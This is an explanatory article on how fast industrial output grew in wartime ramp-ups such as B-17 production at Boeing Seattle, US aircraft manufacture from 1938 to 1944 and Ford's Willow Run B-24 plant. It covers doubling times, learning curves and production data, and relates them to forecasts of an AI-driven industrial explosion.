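# Wartime and emergency production ramp-ups as evidence on how fast industry can grow

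## How the speed of a production ramp-up is measured

A production ramp-up is the period between deciding to make something and making it at the planned rate, whether in one plant or across a whole industry. Most ramp-ups are commercial, and firms carry them out at the pace that expected profit justifies. A few have happened in wars and epidemics, when governments wanted bombers, ships, penicillin, vaccines or artillery shells as fast as possible and cost mattered much less than usual. Those emergencies are some of the best evidence of how quickly people can expand the output of complicated goods.

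Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to set off an "industrial explosion", very fast growth of physical output once AI and robots can build more factories and robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The fastest wartime and emergency ramp-ups on record provide an imperfect check on this claim, because humans did the work in all of them. Their measured speed also depends on which months are counted. For the same bomber programme, the doubling time can be about two months or nearly a year.

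### The stages of a ramp-up

Making a complex product at scale takes roughly six stages. Engineers design the product. Builders put up a factory or clear space in an existing one. Toolmakers supply the dies, special machines and jigs (frames that hold a part in place for drilling or joining). Managers arrange supplies of materials and parts, and hire and train workers. The next stage is commissioning, which means starting the plant, testing it and correcting it until it runs as intended. Output then climbs to the full rate.

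In an emergency, many of the stages of a ramp-up overlap. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reconstructs the dates for Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which made the B-17 heavy bomber. Boeing began a large extension of the building in May 1940. In July the War Department ordered 512 bombers of a new version, the B-17E. Boeing set up a tooling department in August, because the redesign had made about three-quarters of its old tools useless, and began a still larger extension in October. It did not begin mass hiring until August 1941, when the first bombers were nearing final assembly. Over the next six months the number of direct workers rose from 9,972 to 21,083. The plant delivered its first five B-17Es in September 1941.

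Construction and tooling overlapped for most of a year, and hiring continued during the first deliveries. Design had to come earlier, because toolmakers cannot cut a die for a part whose shape is undecided. Boeing had already done most of the design work, having first built the B-17 in 1935 and produced 134 of the earlier versions. A ramp-up timed from a mostly finished design will look shorter than one timed from when scientists are still working out whether the product is possible.

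When stages overlap, the total time is the length of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Suppose the building takes ten months, the tools fourteen and the training six. If all three start together, they take fourteen months, and finishing the building sooner would not shorten the total. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, reports that the aircraft maker Martin was supposed to have its Omaha plant completely equipped by 1 January 1942, but had only half its machine tools on that date. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a factory today takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. They think most of the workers could train during construction.

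The last two stages are harder to shorten by working in parallel. People do not yet understand the new process well, so yields (the share of output that is usable) and production rates both start low, as *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* explains. Experiments to fix the process also take machine time away from production. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, describe the work as closing the gaps between the written recipe for the process and how the plant runs it at large volume. Both papers use "ramp-up" only for this final stretch, so durations from the management literature tend to look shorter than those counted from the decision to produce.

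In *Statistical Parameters in Planning Aero-Engine Production*, Atkinson and Harris (1963) studied nine British military jet engines that seven factories built in the early 1950s. Monthly output generally followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off towards the peak. The time from first output to peak was usually 15 to 21 months, and most commonly 18. The factory made a significant difference, but the size of the engine and the scale of output did not. The sample is small, and Atkinson and Harris treat their conclusions as tentative.

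### Time to first unit, time to rate and doubling time

Time to first unit is the time from the decision to produce until the first acceptable product. Boeing delivered its first B-17Es 14 months after the order of July 1940. Time to rate is the time from the same decision until output reaches the planned rate, so it depends on which plan is used. Boeing's plant extensions and extra machine tools were meant to give a capacity of 75 bombers a month. Deliveries reached 100 a month in July 1942, so the time to rate was at most two years. Output at the same plant peaked at 362 a month in March 1944, and if that peak is the target, the time to rate is 44 months.

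Doubling time is the time in which a quantity doubles. For any two observations,

doubling time = elapsed time / log₂(final output / initial output)

The number of doublings in a production increase is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. An eightfold rise is three doublings, so if it took a year, the doubling time was four months. Yearly multipliers, which Denain and Rivière use, convert in the same way. They put the growth of American fighter production during the Second World War at 2.8-fold a year, which gives a doubling time of 12 / log₂(2.8), or about 8 months.

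The doubling time depends on the starting date and on output at that date. For example, a plant might make nothing for 18 months after the decision, then 10 machines a month, and 15 months later 120 a month. That twelvefold rise is 3.58 doublings, so the doubling time measured from first output is 15 / 3.58, or 4.2 months. Spreading the same rise over all 33 months since the decision gives 9.2 months, although strictly the formula has no answer for the full period because output at the decision was zero. If the plant had made only one machine in its first month of production, the doubling time from first output would drop to 2.2 months, even though the plant started worse and reached the same final output.

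When output follows an S-shaped curve, its doubling time always lengthens as it nears its peak. Between September 1941 and July 1942, B-17 output at Seattle rose from 5 a month to 100, a doubling time of 2.3 months. From May 1943 to March 1944 it rose from 200 to 362, a doubling time of almost 12 months. On the average curve that Atkinson and Harris fitted, a factory goes from about 26% of peak output to 52% between the sixth and ninth months, then takes nine more months for its next and last doubling. A doubling time taken from the steep part of the curve is therefore a poor guide to later growth, and it leaves out the long wait before the curve began. It is safest to report the waiting time and the doubling time separately, along with the starting and ending outputs.

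### One product, one industry, a whole economy

The B-17 figures describe one product in one plant, so they don't show how fast the whole industry grew. That rate depends on what one counts. *The Production Record* gives several measures for American aircraft manufacture between 1940 and 1944. The doubling times below are calculated from its growth figures, assuming an interval of 48 months.

| Measure | Growth, 1940 to 1944 | Doubling time |
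|---|---|---|
| Weight of airframes | 45-fold | 8.7 months |
| Money value of output | 30-fold | 9.8 months |
| Number of military aircraft | 16-fold | 12 months |
| Workers | perhaps 16-fold | 12 months |
| Factory floor space | perhaps 12-fold | 13.4 months |

The number of aircraft built understates the growth in production because aircraft got much heavier over the period. Their total weight is probably a better measure of how much manufacturing was done. The workforce and floor-space figures are rough because subcontractors did a large part of the work and historians could only estimate their share.

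None of these numbers is the growth rate of an economy. If an industry accounts for 1% of a country's output and grows sixteenfold while everything else stays the same, total output rises by 15%. In wartime, other production also changes. Car factories switched to making military vehicles, so part of the growth in weapons production was a transfer from other goods. A single industry can draw steel, machine tools and trained people from other industries, but an economy as a whole can draw on outside resources only through trade. The difference appears in Binder's own modelling, where robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time.

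How fast output of a product grows also depends on how much of it is already being made. Denain and Rivière estimate that output of humanoid robots was about 16,000 in 2025 and doubling every 6 months, while output of robotic arms was about 570,000 and doubling every 8 years. They doubt that the humanoid figure is a reliable trend, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far want the machines for research or marketing.

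### The learning curve

The hours of labour that go into each unit usually fall as a factory makes more of them. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the regularity in 1936. Each time the total number of aircraft built doubles, labour per aircraft falls by the same percentage. As a formula,

y = a x^b

where x is the number of units built so far, y is the labour hours per unit, a is the hours for the first unit, and b is a negative number that fixes how steep the fall is. Engineers name a curve by what remains after each doubling. On an 80% curve the second unit takes 80% of the hours of the first, the fourth takes 80% of the hours of the second, and so on, which makes b equal to ln(0.80) / ln(2), or about −0.322.

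Johnstone (2022), in *Second Source Manufacturing*, gives an example of an 80% learning curve in which the first unit takes 20,000 hours. The second unit takes 16,000 hours, the fourth 12,800, the eighth 10,240 and the 150th about 3,990 (20,000 × 150^−0.322). The hours per unit fall by nearly half by the eighth unit, then by only about 6,250 more over the next 142 units.

The variable y has two definitions that are easy to confuse. Wright used it for the average hours per unit over all units built so far, as Colasuonno (1967) points out in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. J. R. Crawford, who worked from wartime aircraft data, used it for the hours an individual unit takes. Johnstone's example follows Crawford, so the 150th unit takes 3,990 hours. Under Wright's definition, 3,990 hours would be the average for the first 150 units, and the 150th would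 take only about 2,700.

Learning-curve slopes differ a good deal between kinds of work. Atkinson and Harris found about 84% for assembling jet engines and 88% for machining their parts, where the machine sets more of the pace. Mishina's fit for the B-17 is steeper, at about 72%. The average B-17 airframe took 142,837 direct labour hours in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944.

Monthly output is roughly the labour hours worked in the month divided by the hours each unit takes, so a fall in hours per unit does not by itself show how fast production grew. If a factory halves its hours per unit but also halves its workforce, it makes no more than before. Output can also double while hours per unit stay the same, if the factory doubles its staff and has enough space, tools and materials.

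The American aircraft industry grew mostly by adding workers. Its output, measured by airframe weight, rose 45-fold while its workforce grew perhaps 16-fold, so output per worker rose a little under threefold. Of the five and a half doublings in output, about four came from adding workers and the rest from higher output per worker. At Boeing's Seattle plant, by contrast, the number of direct workers peaked in February 1942 and then hovered around 17,000, and most of the plant and tooling was in place by May. Output still more than tripled between July 1942 and March 1944, almost entirely because each bomber needed less labour.

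It is not clear why each airframe came to need less labour. Mishina doubts that the cause was workers' growing experience, as the name "learning curve" implies, because experienced workers kept leaving and newcomers with only a year or two in a factory set the plant's records. He puts more weight on how production was organised. The time an airframe spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944, which let the plant turn out several times as many airframes without a larger building.

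When production grows steadily, total output, the monthly rate and elapsed time all rise together, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that if output grows roughly exponentially, a rule that ties cost to accumulated production and one that ties it to time yield similar predictions. The choice between them may matter little for an ordinary forecast, but it matters for a crash programme. If labour hours per unit fall because more units have been built, building faster brings the savings sooner. But if they fall as engineers find and fix problems, which takes months, a factory that fits three years of production into one will reach the same total with less improvement, and will need more workers than the experience curve predicts.

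## American aircraft production, 1938 to 1944

In 1938 the American aircraft industry made fewer than 4,000 planes, civilian and military together. Most plants ran little more than one shift a day, and skilled mechanics built each aircraft from start to finish, adjusting the parts as they went. In March 1944 alone, the industry delivered 9,113 military aircraft, which were generally much larger and more complicated than the planes of 1940. The expansion had begun more than three years before the United States entered the war, and foreign governments paid for much of its first stage.

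### Foreign orders

Britain and France, trying to catch up with the German air force, ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and September 1939. Most were trainers or models that the US Army Air Corps (later the Army Air Forces) considered close to obsolete. When war broke out, a neutrality law barred arms exports to the warring countries until Congress lifted the embargo in November. In March 1940 the Air Corps agreed to let the two allies buy its latest models. It expected to wait longer for its own planes, but thought the extra factory capacity was worth the delay. Britain took over the French contracts after France fell, and by the end of September 1940 its planned purchases came to more than 14,000 planes.

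By February 1941, British and French buyers had also committed about $123 million to expanding factories and speeding up production, according to "Expansion of Aircraft Production", another chapter of the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the American government enlarged its own programme in June 1940. The chapter tentatively suggests that their money made production peak up to a year earlier.

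That estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, but the dates make it plausible. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had yet made a plane. Existing plants, many already extended, had to sustain production through the first year of the war.

### The stalled contracts and the Defense Plant Corporation

On 16 May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. The industry's maximum capacity that summer was estimated at about 15,000, which was probably too high. Air Corps officers were ready to negotiate contracts by mid-June, but seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. On 28 June Congress had cut the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% of cost to 8%, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also objected to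 tax rules under which, they said, they would need 16 to 20 years to write off a new factory, when the emergency might be over in a few.

Congress gave way in early October, replacing the fixed profit limit with a tax on excess profits and letting firms write off emergency plants over five years. The dispute had held up contracts for a little under four months, but not all of that time was lost. In mid-August the War Department had authorised manufacturers to start buying jigs, dies, tools and materials before signing anything, and these would cost more than the new buildings.

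Even with tax relief, many companies and banks would not put money into factories that might have no customers after the war, so the federal government paid for most of them. It did this mainly through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the government's lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The Defense Plant Corporation usually built a plant, kept ownership and leased it to a manufacturer. Alternatively, a firm could borrow the money to build a plant, and the government would reimburse the full cost in up to five annual instalments.

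The government paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. About 61% of the investment supervised by the Army Air Forces went to machinery and equipment, and 35% went to buildings. Some of the money was wasted. For example, Higgins Aircraft's plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and produced two transport planes before the war ended.

### How fast floor space and output grew

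The growth in floor space at airframe, engine and propeller plants shows fairly directly how quickly the country built the industry. (An airframe is an aircraft without its engines, propellers and much of its equipment.) The areas below come from *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Date | Floor space, million sq ft | Doubling time since previous date |
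|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | 9.5 | |
| January 1940 | 13.1 | 25 months |
| January 1941 | 25.5 | 12.5 months |
| January 1943 | 117.1 | 11 months |
| December 1943 | 175.0 | 19 months |

Over the whole period, floor space grew 18.5-fold, doubling about every 14 months on average. Output grew faster, with the weight of aircraft produced per year rising about 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, doubling about every ten months on average.

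Output doubled every ten months on average, but growth had slowed greatly by 1944. The yearly airframe weights in *The Production Record* imply doubling times of 6.4 months between 1940 and 1941, 6.7 months between 1941 and 1942, 9.5 months between 1942 and 1943, and 22 months between 1943 and 1944. The last figure is weak evidence of what the factories could do, because the government cut its orders after March 1944. Employment in the plants that the Army Air Forces supervised fell by more than 20% in 1944.

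Individual factories took much longer than six months to get going. New assembly plants took an average of 31 months from the start of construction to reach full operation, including 18 months to produce their first acceptable aircraft. Expanding a plant already in production and bringing it up to its new schedule took about 21 months. The government signed construction contracts for bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha in February and March 1941, but in December 1942 all four were running at 20% of capacity or less.

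Output could double in six or seven months because older plants were still growing while dozens of new ones were under construction. During 1942 the country passed the rate of 50,000 planes a year that Roosevelt had asked for roughly two years earlier, and most of the new plants reached full operation only in 1943. A factory started at the time of Pearl Harbor and completed at the average pace would have reached full production in the summer of 1944, after aircraft output had peaked.

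### From machine tools to materials to labour

Until the end of 1942 the industry was short of factories and, above all, machine tools (the powered machines that cut and shape metal). Only a few specialised firms made these tools, and they could not easily expand. In the spring of 1941 Curtiss-Wright, Ford, Allison and Continental were all late with engines because they lacked tools. Shortages at small subcontractors also delayed production, since a missing part could hold up a finished airframe. After Pearl Harbor the government pooled the most common tools and assigned them to manufacturers. By mid-1943 the country had a substantial surplus of machine tools.

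As tools became easier to get, materials became the main complaint, especially aluminium. In 1940 the United States had one aluminium producer, the Aluminum Company of America. The Air Corps lacked the data to forecast its needs, and the early estimates were far too low. Aircraft makers also needed the metal in particular forms, such as forgings, extrusions and high-strength sheet. The material and tool shortages overlapped, with a lack of aluminium tubes and forgings already delaying bombers and fighters early in 1941. Material shortages stopped being a general limit after the summer of 1943, by which time the Controlled Materials Plan, a central system for allocating steel, copper and aluminium, had come into force.

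Officials disagreed about how much material shortages were delaying aircraft production. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, blamed late aircraft mainly on management, while the Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials. Other officials accused manufacturers of ordering materials badly and hoarding them. Shortages and hoarding overlap as explanations, because firms hoard when they expect shortages, and hoarding makes the shortages worse.

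Labour was the last of the three to cause general alarm. Employment, including at subcontractors, rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943, doubling in under 11 months on average. Manufacturers did this by dividing the work into simple tasks and hiring people with no factory experience, many of them women. Turnover was so high in 1942 that they had to hire 2,100 workers for every 1,000 they gained. *The Production Record* expresses doubt that the industry as a whole ever ran out of workers. Skilled workers were harder to find, because they were needed to supervise the beginners.

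Managers may have been even scarcer. On average, the five leading airframe companies each employed 3,500 people at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record* quotes a study that lists the time firms needed to build larger management teams among the main limits on the expansion. This shortage lasted through the successive shortages of tools, materials and labour, and money could not shorten it much.

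### From the drawing board to the 500th aircraft

Designing an aircraft and getting it into quantity production took years even in wartime. *Problems of Accelerating Aircraft Production During World War II* (Lilley and others, 1946) reports that most models needed two to three years from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and that nearly all then took more than a year to go from the fifth to the 500th.

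The official history gives broadly similar dates for major combat aircraft. For the ten with enough dates to calculate both intervals, the medians are about 34 months from the start of design to the first production aircraft and about 12 months from then to the 500th.

| Aircraft | Design started | First production aircraft | 500th accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-40 fighter | March 1937 | May 1940 | November 1940 |
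| B-24 bomber | September 1938 | June 1941 | June 1942 |
| P-51 fighter | May 1940 | August 1941 | May 1942 |
| B-29 bomber | June 1940 | July 1943 | July 1944 |
| A-26 bomber | January 1941 | September 1943 | November 1944 |

Wartime urgency shortened the time from starting a design to building the 500th aircraft. Designs begun before 1939 took about four and a quarter years, excluding the B-17, which politics had delayed, and later ones took about three. But engineers had started work on every major combat aircraft in the official list before the United States entered the war, so the mobilisation increased production of designs that already existed or were well advanced.

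Those designs also kept changing. Manufacturers asked the government to freeze them, since a mass-production line depends on identical parts arriving in a fixed order. But combat crews wanted more armour, guns, range and radio equipment, and crews in North Africa needed different things from crews in the Arctic. Mishina counts 155 engineering changes to the B-17E, 760 to the B-17F and 634 to the B-17G.

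As a compromise, the Army Air Forces let factories build a standard model and had other workshops alter it afterwards. The first of these modification centres opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and 12 were running by July. In all there were 28, though never all at once, and they employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. A plane might need a dozen hours of extra work or many hundreds. The centres kept the assembly lines moving, but this meant doing some of the work twice, as when they had to remove equipment that a factory had just installed. The Army Air Forces did not risk holding up production to move more of the changes back into the factories until the summer of 1944, when it had enough planes.

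Some production records look better than they should because they leave out modification work. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), for example, uses manufacturers' monthly reports of labour hours per aircraft, which cover standard aircraft before modification. Counts of finished planes also don't show shortages of spare parts. Under pressure to deliver complete aircraft, the Air Corps had ordered too few spares, and by the summer of 1941 it was using about a fifth of its new planes to supply parts for the others.

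### What raised productivity

Labour per aircraft fell by very different amounts in different plants. Between January 1943 and January 1944, the hours needed to build a P-47 fighter at Republic's Farmingdale plant fell from 22,200 to 9,100, or 59%, while the hours needed to build a B-25 bomber at North American's Inglewood plant fell from 14,800 to 10,700, or 28%. Across US manufacturing as a whole, however, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*.

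Mishina's study of Boeing's Seattle plant, which puts the organisation of production ahead of workers' experience, also tests statistically what kind of experience mattered. He used 40 months of data, from September 1941 to December 1944, and tried several measures of experience in the same regression. One was the number of months elapsed, another was the number of bombers built so far, and another was Z, the highest monthly output the plant had yet reached. All three versions fitted the data closely, but he preferred the one with Z because the errors of the other two followed a clear pattern. With capital per hour of labour held constant, the equation with Z comes to

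hours per airframe ∝ X^−0.27 × Z^−0.52

where X is the current month's output. Each doubling of the plant's record cut labour per airframe by about 30%, and each doubling of current output cut it by another 17%. When Mishina put the number of bombers built so far into the equation alongside Z, its estimated effect was close to zero.

The result depends heavily on what happened when Boeing cut production back. Labour per airframe rose from 15,316 hours in August 1944 to 21,357 in December. Elapsed time and total bombers built can only increase, so an equation based on either predicts that hours will keep falling. But Boeing had also begun refitting the plant for the B-29 that year. Mishina concedes that confusion from the refit may have hidden continued learning. He thinks the cutback is the better explanation, though it is hard to be sure from a single plant.

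Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use far more data. They collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and Ford's military vehicles, unit costs for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. They could separate the effect of experience from that of time because war production rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, mostly for military reasons, instead of growing steadily. They conclude that experience, measured by cumulative output, and a general time trend each account for about half of the fall in costs.

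Suppose a product's unit cost halves over three years, split evenly between experience and time, so that each multiplies the cost by about 0.71. A crash programme that made the same number of units in one year would get the whole effect of experience but only a third of the effect of time, so its unit cost would fall by about 37% instead of 50%. The time trend covers everything that improved regardless of how many units had been made, so it doesn't explain why costs fell. The even split is an average, and Lafond and colleagues stress that products varied a lot in how much they responded to experience.

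Ilzetzki thinks ordinary learning-curve studies partly reverse cause and effect. The government gave more orders to plants it expected to deliver, so productive plants built up more output. In his data on 61 aircraft plants, those that accumulated more output had already been more productive in the preceding year.

To get around this, he looks for changes in demand that were unrelated to a plant's own performance. He predicts demand for each model at each plant from that month's output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. He reasons that generals chose between bombers and fighters on military grounds, even if officials then chose between bomber plants based on the plants' records. The method could mislead if plants making the same type taught each other, because productivity might then rise without extra orders. Boeing, for example, helped Douglas and Vega build the B-17.

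Ilzetzki finds that a 1% rise in demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of 1% within a year. If that ratio held for large increases, doubling a plant's orders would make it about 26% more productive, but it would still need nearly 60% more labour and capital to fill them. Plants that were already running their buildings or workers hard at the start of the war gained 60% to 100% more than the others. They were more likely to adopt production lines, sent more work to outside plants, and kept absenteeism down better when orders rose.

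Mishina and Ilzetzki agree that plants improved most when orders strained their capacity. Lafond and colleagues' wider data do not support Mishina's rejection of cumulative output as an explanation. For example, the hours needed to build each Ford M-20 armoured car kept falling after monthly output had peaked. Ilzetzki's results cannot settle this dispute, because once he allows for a plant's recent production, its current and cumulative output are almost impossible to tell apart.

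Ilzetzki's evidence casts some doubt on the even split between experience and time. Lafond and colleagues argue that military need, not cost, drove total demand, but they allow that orders for particular equipment may have depended somewhat on cost. If officials favoured plants that were improving quickly, some of the improvement attributed to experience would have happened anyway. Half would then be too high an estimate of experience's share, at least for the plant-level aircraft data. Ilzetzki doesn't give a corrected share, because he compares plants within the same month, which removes any improvement that all of them shared over time.

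## Ford's Willow Run bomber plant

The Ford Motor Company built its Willow Run plant, near Detroit, to make heavy bombers the way it made cars. Ford's target was one B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber, every hour. In April 1944 the plant finished 453 bombers in 468 working hours, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history of the factory by The Henry Ford museum. That was three years after construction began and one month after American output of heavy bombers peaked.

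### From the plan to a bomber an hour

Around the end of 1940, Ford sent its leading production expert, Charles Sorensen, to San Diego, where Consolidated (later Consolidated-Vultee) was building the B-24 it had designed. Sorensen later wrote that workers there fitted each aircraft together like a tailored suit. They did final assembly outdoors on a steel frame that warped in the heat, so each bomber needed its own adjustments. When Consolidated's managers asked how he would do it, he sketched a new factory overnight in his hotel room. Johnstone takes this story from Sorensen's memoirs, which are unlikely to be neutral about another firm's factory.

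According to The Henry Ford, Sorensen's team divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 subassemblies. Separate groups of workers could build these at the same time and bring them together on an assembly line.

The dates below come mainly from Johnstone, The Henry Ford and SlashGear's popular account, *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. The date of the go-ahead comes from a ww2aircraft.net forum discussion between swampyankee and other aviation enthusiasts, and the August 1944 figure comes from History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*.

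| Date | Event | Months since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | Ford receives the go-ahead | |
| March 1941 | Construction begins | 0 |
| May 1942 | Production begins | 14 |
| September 1942 | First delivery | 18 |
| January 1943 | 37 aircraft in the month | 22 |
| November 1943 | 1,000th aircraft | 32 |
| April 1944 | 453 aircraft in 468 working hours | 37 |
| August 1944 | Highest monthly acceptances, 428 | 41 |
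| June 1945 | Last aircraft | 51 |

New wartime assembly plants took an average of eighteen months from the start of construction to the first delivery. Willow Run reached full output in about the 37th month, six months later than average.

### Counting the bombers

*Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the Army Air Forces' wartime statistics, gives the number of aircraft accepted from each plant by year but not by month. Its B-24 totals are as follows.

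| Plant | 1940–41 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Willow Run | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 | 6,792 |
| Consolidated, San Diego | 176 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 | 6,725 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth | 0 | 9 | 1,123 | 1,611 | 0 | 2,743 |
| Douglas, Tulsa | 0 | 8 | 394 | 562 | 0 | 964 |
| North American, Dallas | 0 | 0 | 61 | 905 | 0 | 966 |

Willow Run's acceptances averaged 2 a month in 1942, 108 a month in 1943 and 333 a month in 1944. SlashGear gives 56 aircraft for 1942, more than twice the official number. Some of those may have been finished but not yet accepted at year's end. The popular figure of 37 for January 1943 is probably the same kind of count, so it is only a rough starting point.

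The best month is uncertain too. The official peak is 428 bombers in August 1944, but The Henry Ford reports 453 for April, and another of the museum's pages, *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*, dates the near-hourly rate to March. The 453 may include aircraft that the government accepted later, or sets of parts that Ford shipped elsewhere. The hourly rate also refers to working time. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so 453 bombers in 468 working hours is one every 62 minutes of work, or one every 95 minutes of calendar time.

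Willow Run produced 6,792 complete B-24s and 1,893 "knock-down kits", which many accounts combine into a total of 8,685 bombers. Each kit contained about 80% of the parts for a B-24. Ford sent the kits by road to Fort Worth or Tulsa, where other firms finished the bombers, so adding 8,685 to the output of those plants counts the aircraft built from kits twice. Willow Run made 37% of the 18,190 B-24s in the table, or 48% if the kits are included.

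Between January 1943 and April 1944, monthly output rose from 37 to 453 bombers. That is 3.6 doublings in 15 months, or one every 4.2 months. Including the 22 months from the start of construction to January 1943 spreads the same rise over 37 months and lengthens the doubling time to 10.2 months. If the official peak of 428 is the end point instead, the doubling time is 5.4 months measured from January 1943 and 11.6 months measured from the start of construction.

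People who knew the plant well still expected it to grow faster than it did. Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reports that in February 1943 Edsel Ford, the company's president, told visiting senators he expected 20 bombers a day before the end of the year. That would have been about 500 a month. Charles E. Wilson, vice chairman of the War Production Board, also promised 500 a month "by the time the next snow flies". The plant never reached that rate. If it finished its 1,000th bomber in November, the official total for the year implies that it was making between 160 and 320 a month by the end of 1943.

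### What caused the delay

Ford's first problem was that Consolidated had drawings for only about 80% of the aircraft, and many of them contradicted one another. Some disagreed with the loft boards, the full-size outlines from which aircraft makers took the curves of the wings and fuselage. Consolidated's skilled workers knew about these problems and resolved them on the shop floor. Ford planned to press parts in dies and hire people who had never built an aircraft, so its drawings had to be complete. Its engineers turned about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. Johnstone says they had to redo 30,000.

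Ford built 21,000 jigs and fixtures but used only 11,000. It scrapped the others because the original drawings contained errors or the design had since changed.

Ford also pressed aluminium parts with hard steel dies, whereas aircraft makers used dies of softer metal. Forum posters, including swampyankee, quote the historian Irving Holley, who found that Ford made 29,000 dies, used no more than about 15,000 and had to rework some 2,400 of those. The posters add that aluminium behaves differently from steel under a press, and that the dies scarred the early parts. The Henry Ford museum describes the steel dies as more precise, longer-lasting and perfectly safe for aluminium. Both accounts can be right if reworking the dies solved the problem.

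Design changes made all of this worse. Every B-24 plant had to cope with them, but Ford had put more of its effort into tools that a change could make useless. In a plant that builds by hand, mechanics can often make a change with the tools they already have, while Ford had to alter dies, jigs and the order of work along the line. Its managers blamed the constant changes when Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943. According to the museum's account, Truman dismissed this as an excuse. Members of his committee were more sympathetic after the second visit, telling reporters that design changes and a shortage of workers had held back output and that the plant had improved greatly in a year.

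Some of the forum posters think even the low early output figures overstate Ford's achievement. They claim, without citing a source, that its first 800 B-24s were useless for combat and that the first usable one appeared in July 1943. The date fits Ford's delivery of its first B-24H, which had a gun turret in the nose, on 30 June 1943. But the missing turret can't by itself have made Ford's earlier bombers worse than Consolidated's, because Consolidated's San Diego line didn't fit nose turrets until August, and modification centres had been adding turrets to earlier aircraft since late 1942.

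Ford also struggled to find and keep workers. The site had been mostly farmland, according to Michigan Tech's local history, so there was little housing nearby for a workforce that eventually passed 42,000. Edsel Ford told the senators that more than 10,000 people had left since the summer of 1942, half of them for the armed forces. The plant employed 30,000 at the time. Nearly all the replacements needed training, and riveters had to learn riveting in classrooms at the plant before they could work on the aircraft, which had more than 300,000 rivets.

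### Why the same tools later saved labour

Sorensen's method required much work before the first good bomber appeared, but it saved some labour on every bomber after that. Because the dies and jigs made the parts match, workers could join them without filing or adjustment, and a beginner could do a job that once needed a skilled mechanic. Dividing the aircraft into subassemblies also let more people work on it at once, with easier access than inside a finished fuselage. Ford later replaced some riveted parts with castings, which eliminated part of the work.

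Johnstone compares plants by hours of labour per pound of airframe. Willow Run's first batch took 21.25 hours per pound and its best took 0.16, while the San Diego plant's best took 0.47. On Johnstone's fitted learning curves, the 1,000th aircraft took about 0.8 hours per pound at Willow Run and about 1.6 at San Diego.

However, San Diego had a long head start. It cut the labour in each B-24 from 24,800 hours in January 1943 to 14,500 in January 1944, according to *The Production Record*. The forum posters think Willow Run only matched San Diego around then, and that it reached its very low figures in mid-1944.

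Johnstone describes Ford's bombers as cheaper, but his figures cover only manufacturing labour, not the scrapped dies and jigs or most of the cost of preparing the plant. In *WWII Weapons cost, mostly aircraft*, a hobbyist's compilation of archival figures, Sinclair (2021) concludes that Willow Run used more tooling and fewer hours but spent about as much per aircraft. This is weak evidence, but the amount of discarded tooling makes his conclusion believable.

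### What other plants learned from the lead plant

Willow Run was a second source, a plant making a product that another firm had designed and made first. A second source can start with some of the lead plant's experience if the two firms manage to pass it on. Johnstone measures how much fails to get across, which he calls learning loss. In symbols,

learning loss = (h₂ − h₁) / (h₀ − h₁)

where h₀ is the estimated hours per pound for the lead plant's first aircraft, h₁ is the lead plant's figure by the time the second source starts, and h₂ is the second source's first figure. A loss of 0% means the new plant starts level with the lead plant, and 100% means it starts from the beginning.

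The table lists Johnstone's results alongside the number of months each plant took to make its 5th and 1,000th aircraft, apparently counted from the date of the order. The forum posters quote these month figures from the 1946 study by Lilley and others.

| Plant | Bomber | Months to 5th | Months to 1,000th | Learning loss | First hours per lb | Best hours per lb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, Seattle | B-17 | 14 | 27 | lead plant | | 0.63 |
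| Douglas, Long Beach | B-17 | 14 | 31 | 12% | 6.12 | 0.51 |
| Lockheed-Vega, Burbank | B-17 | 14 | 32 | 2% | 2.24 | 0.52 |
| Consolidated, San Diego | B-24 | 19 | 29 | lead plant | | 0.47 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth | B-24 | 18 | 36 | 3% | 2.59 | 0.52 |
| Ford, Willow Run | B-24 | 23 | 35 | 106% | 21.25 | 0.16 |
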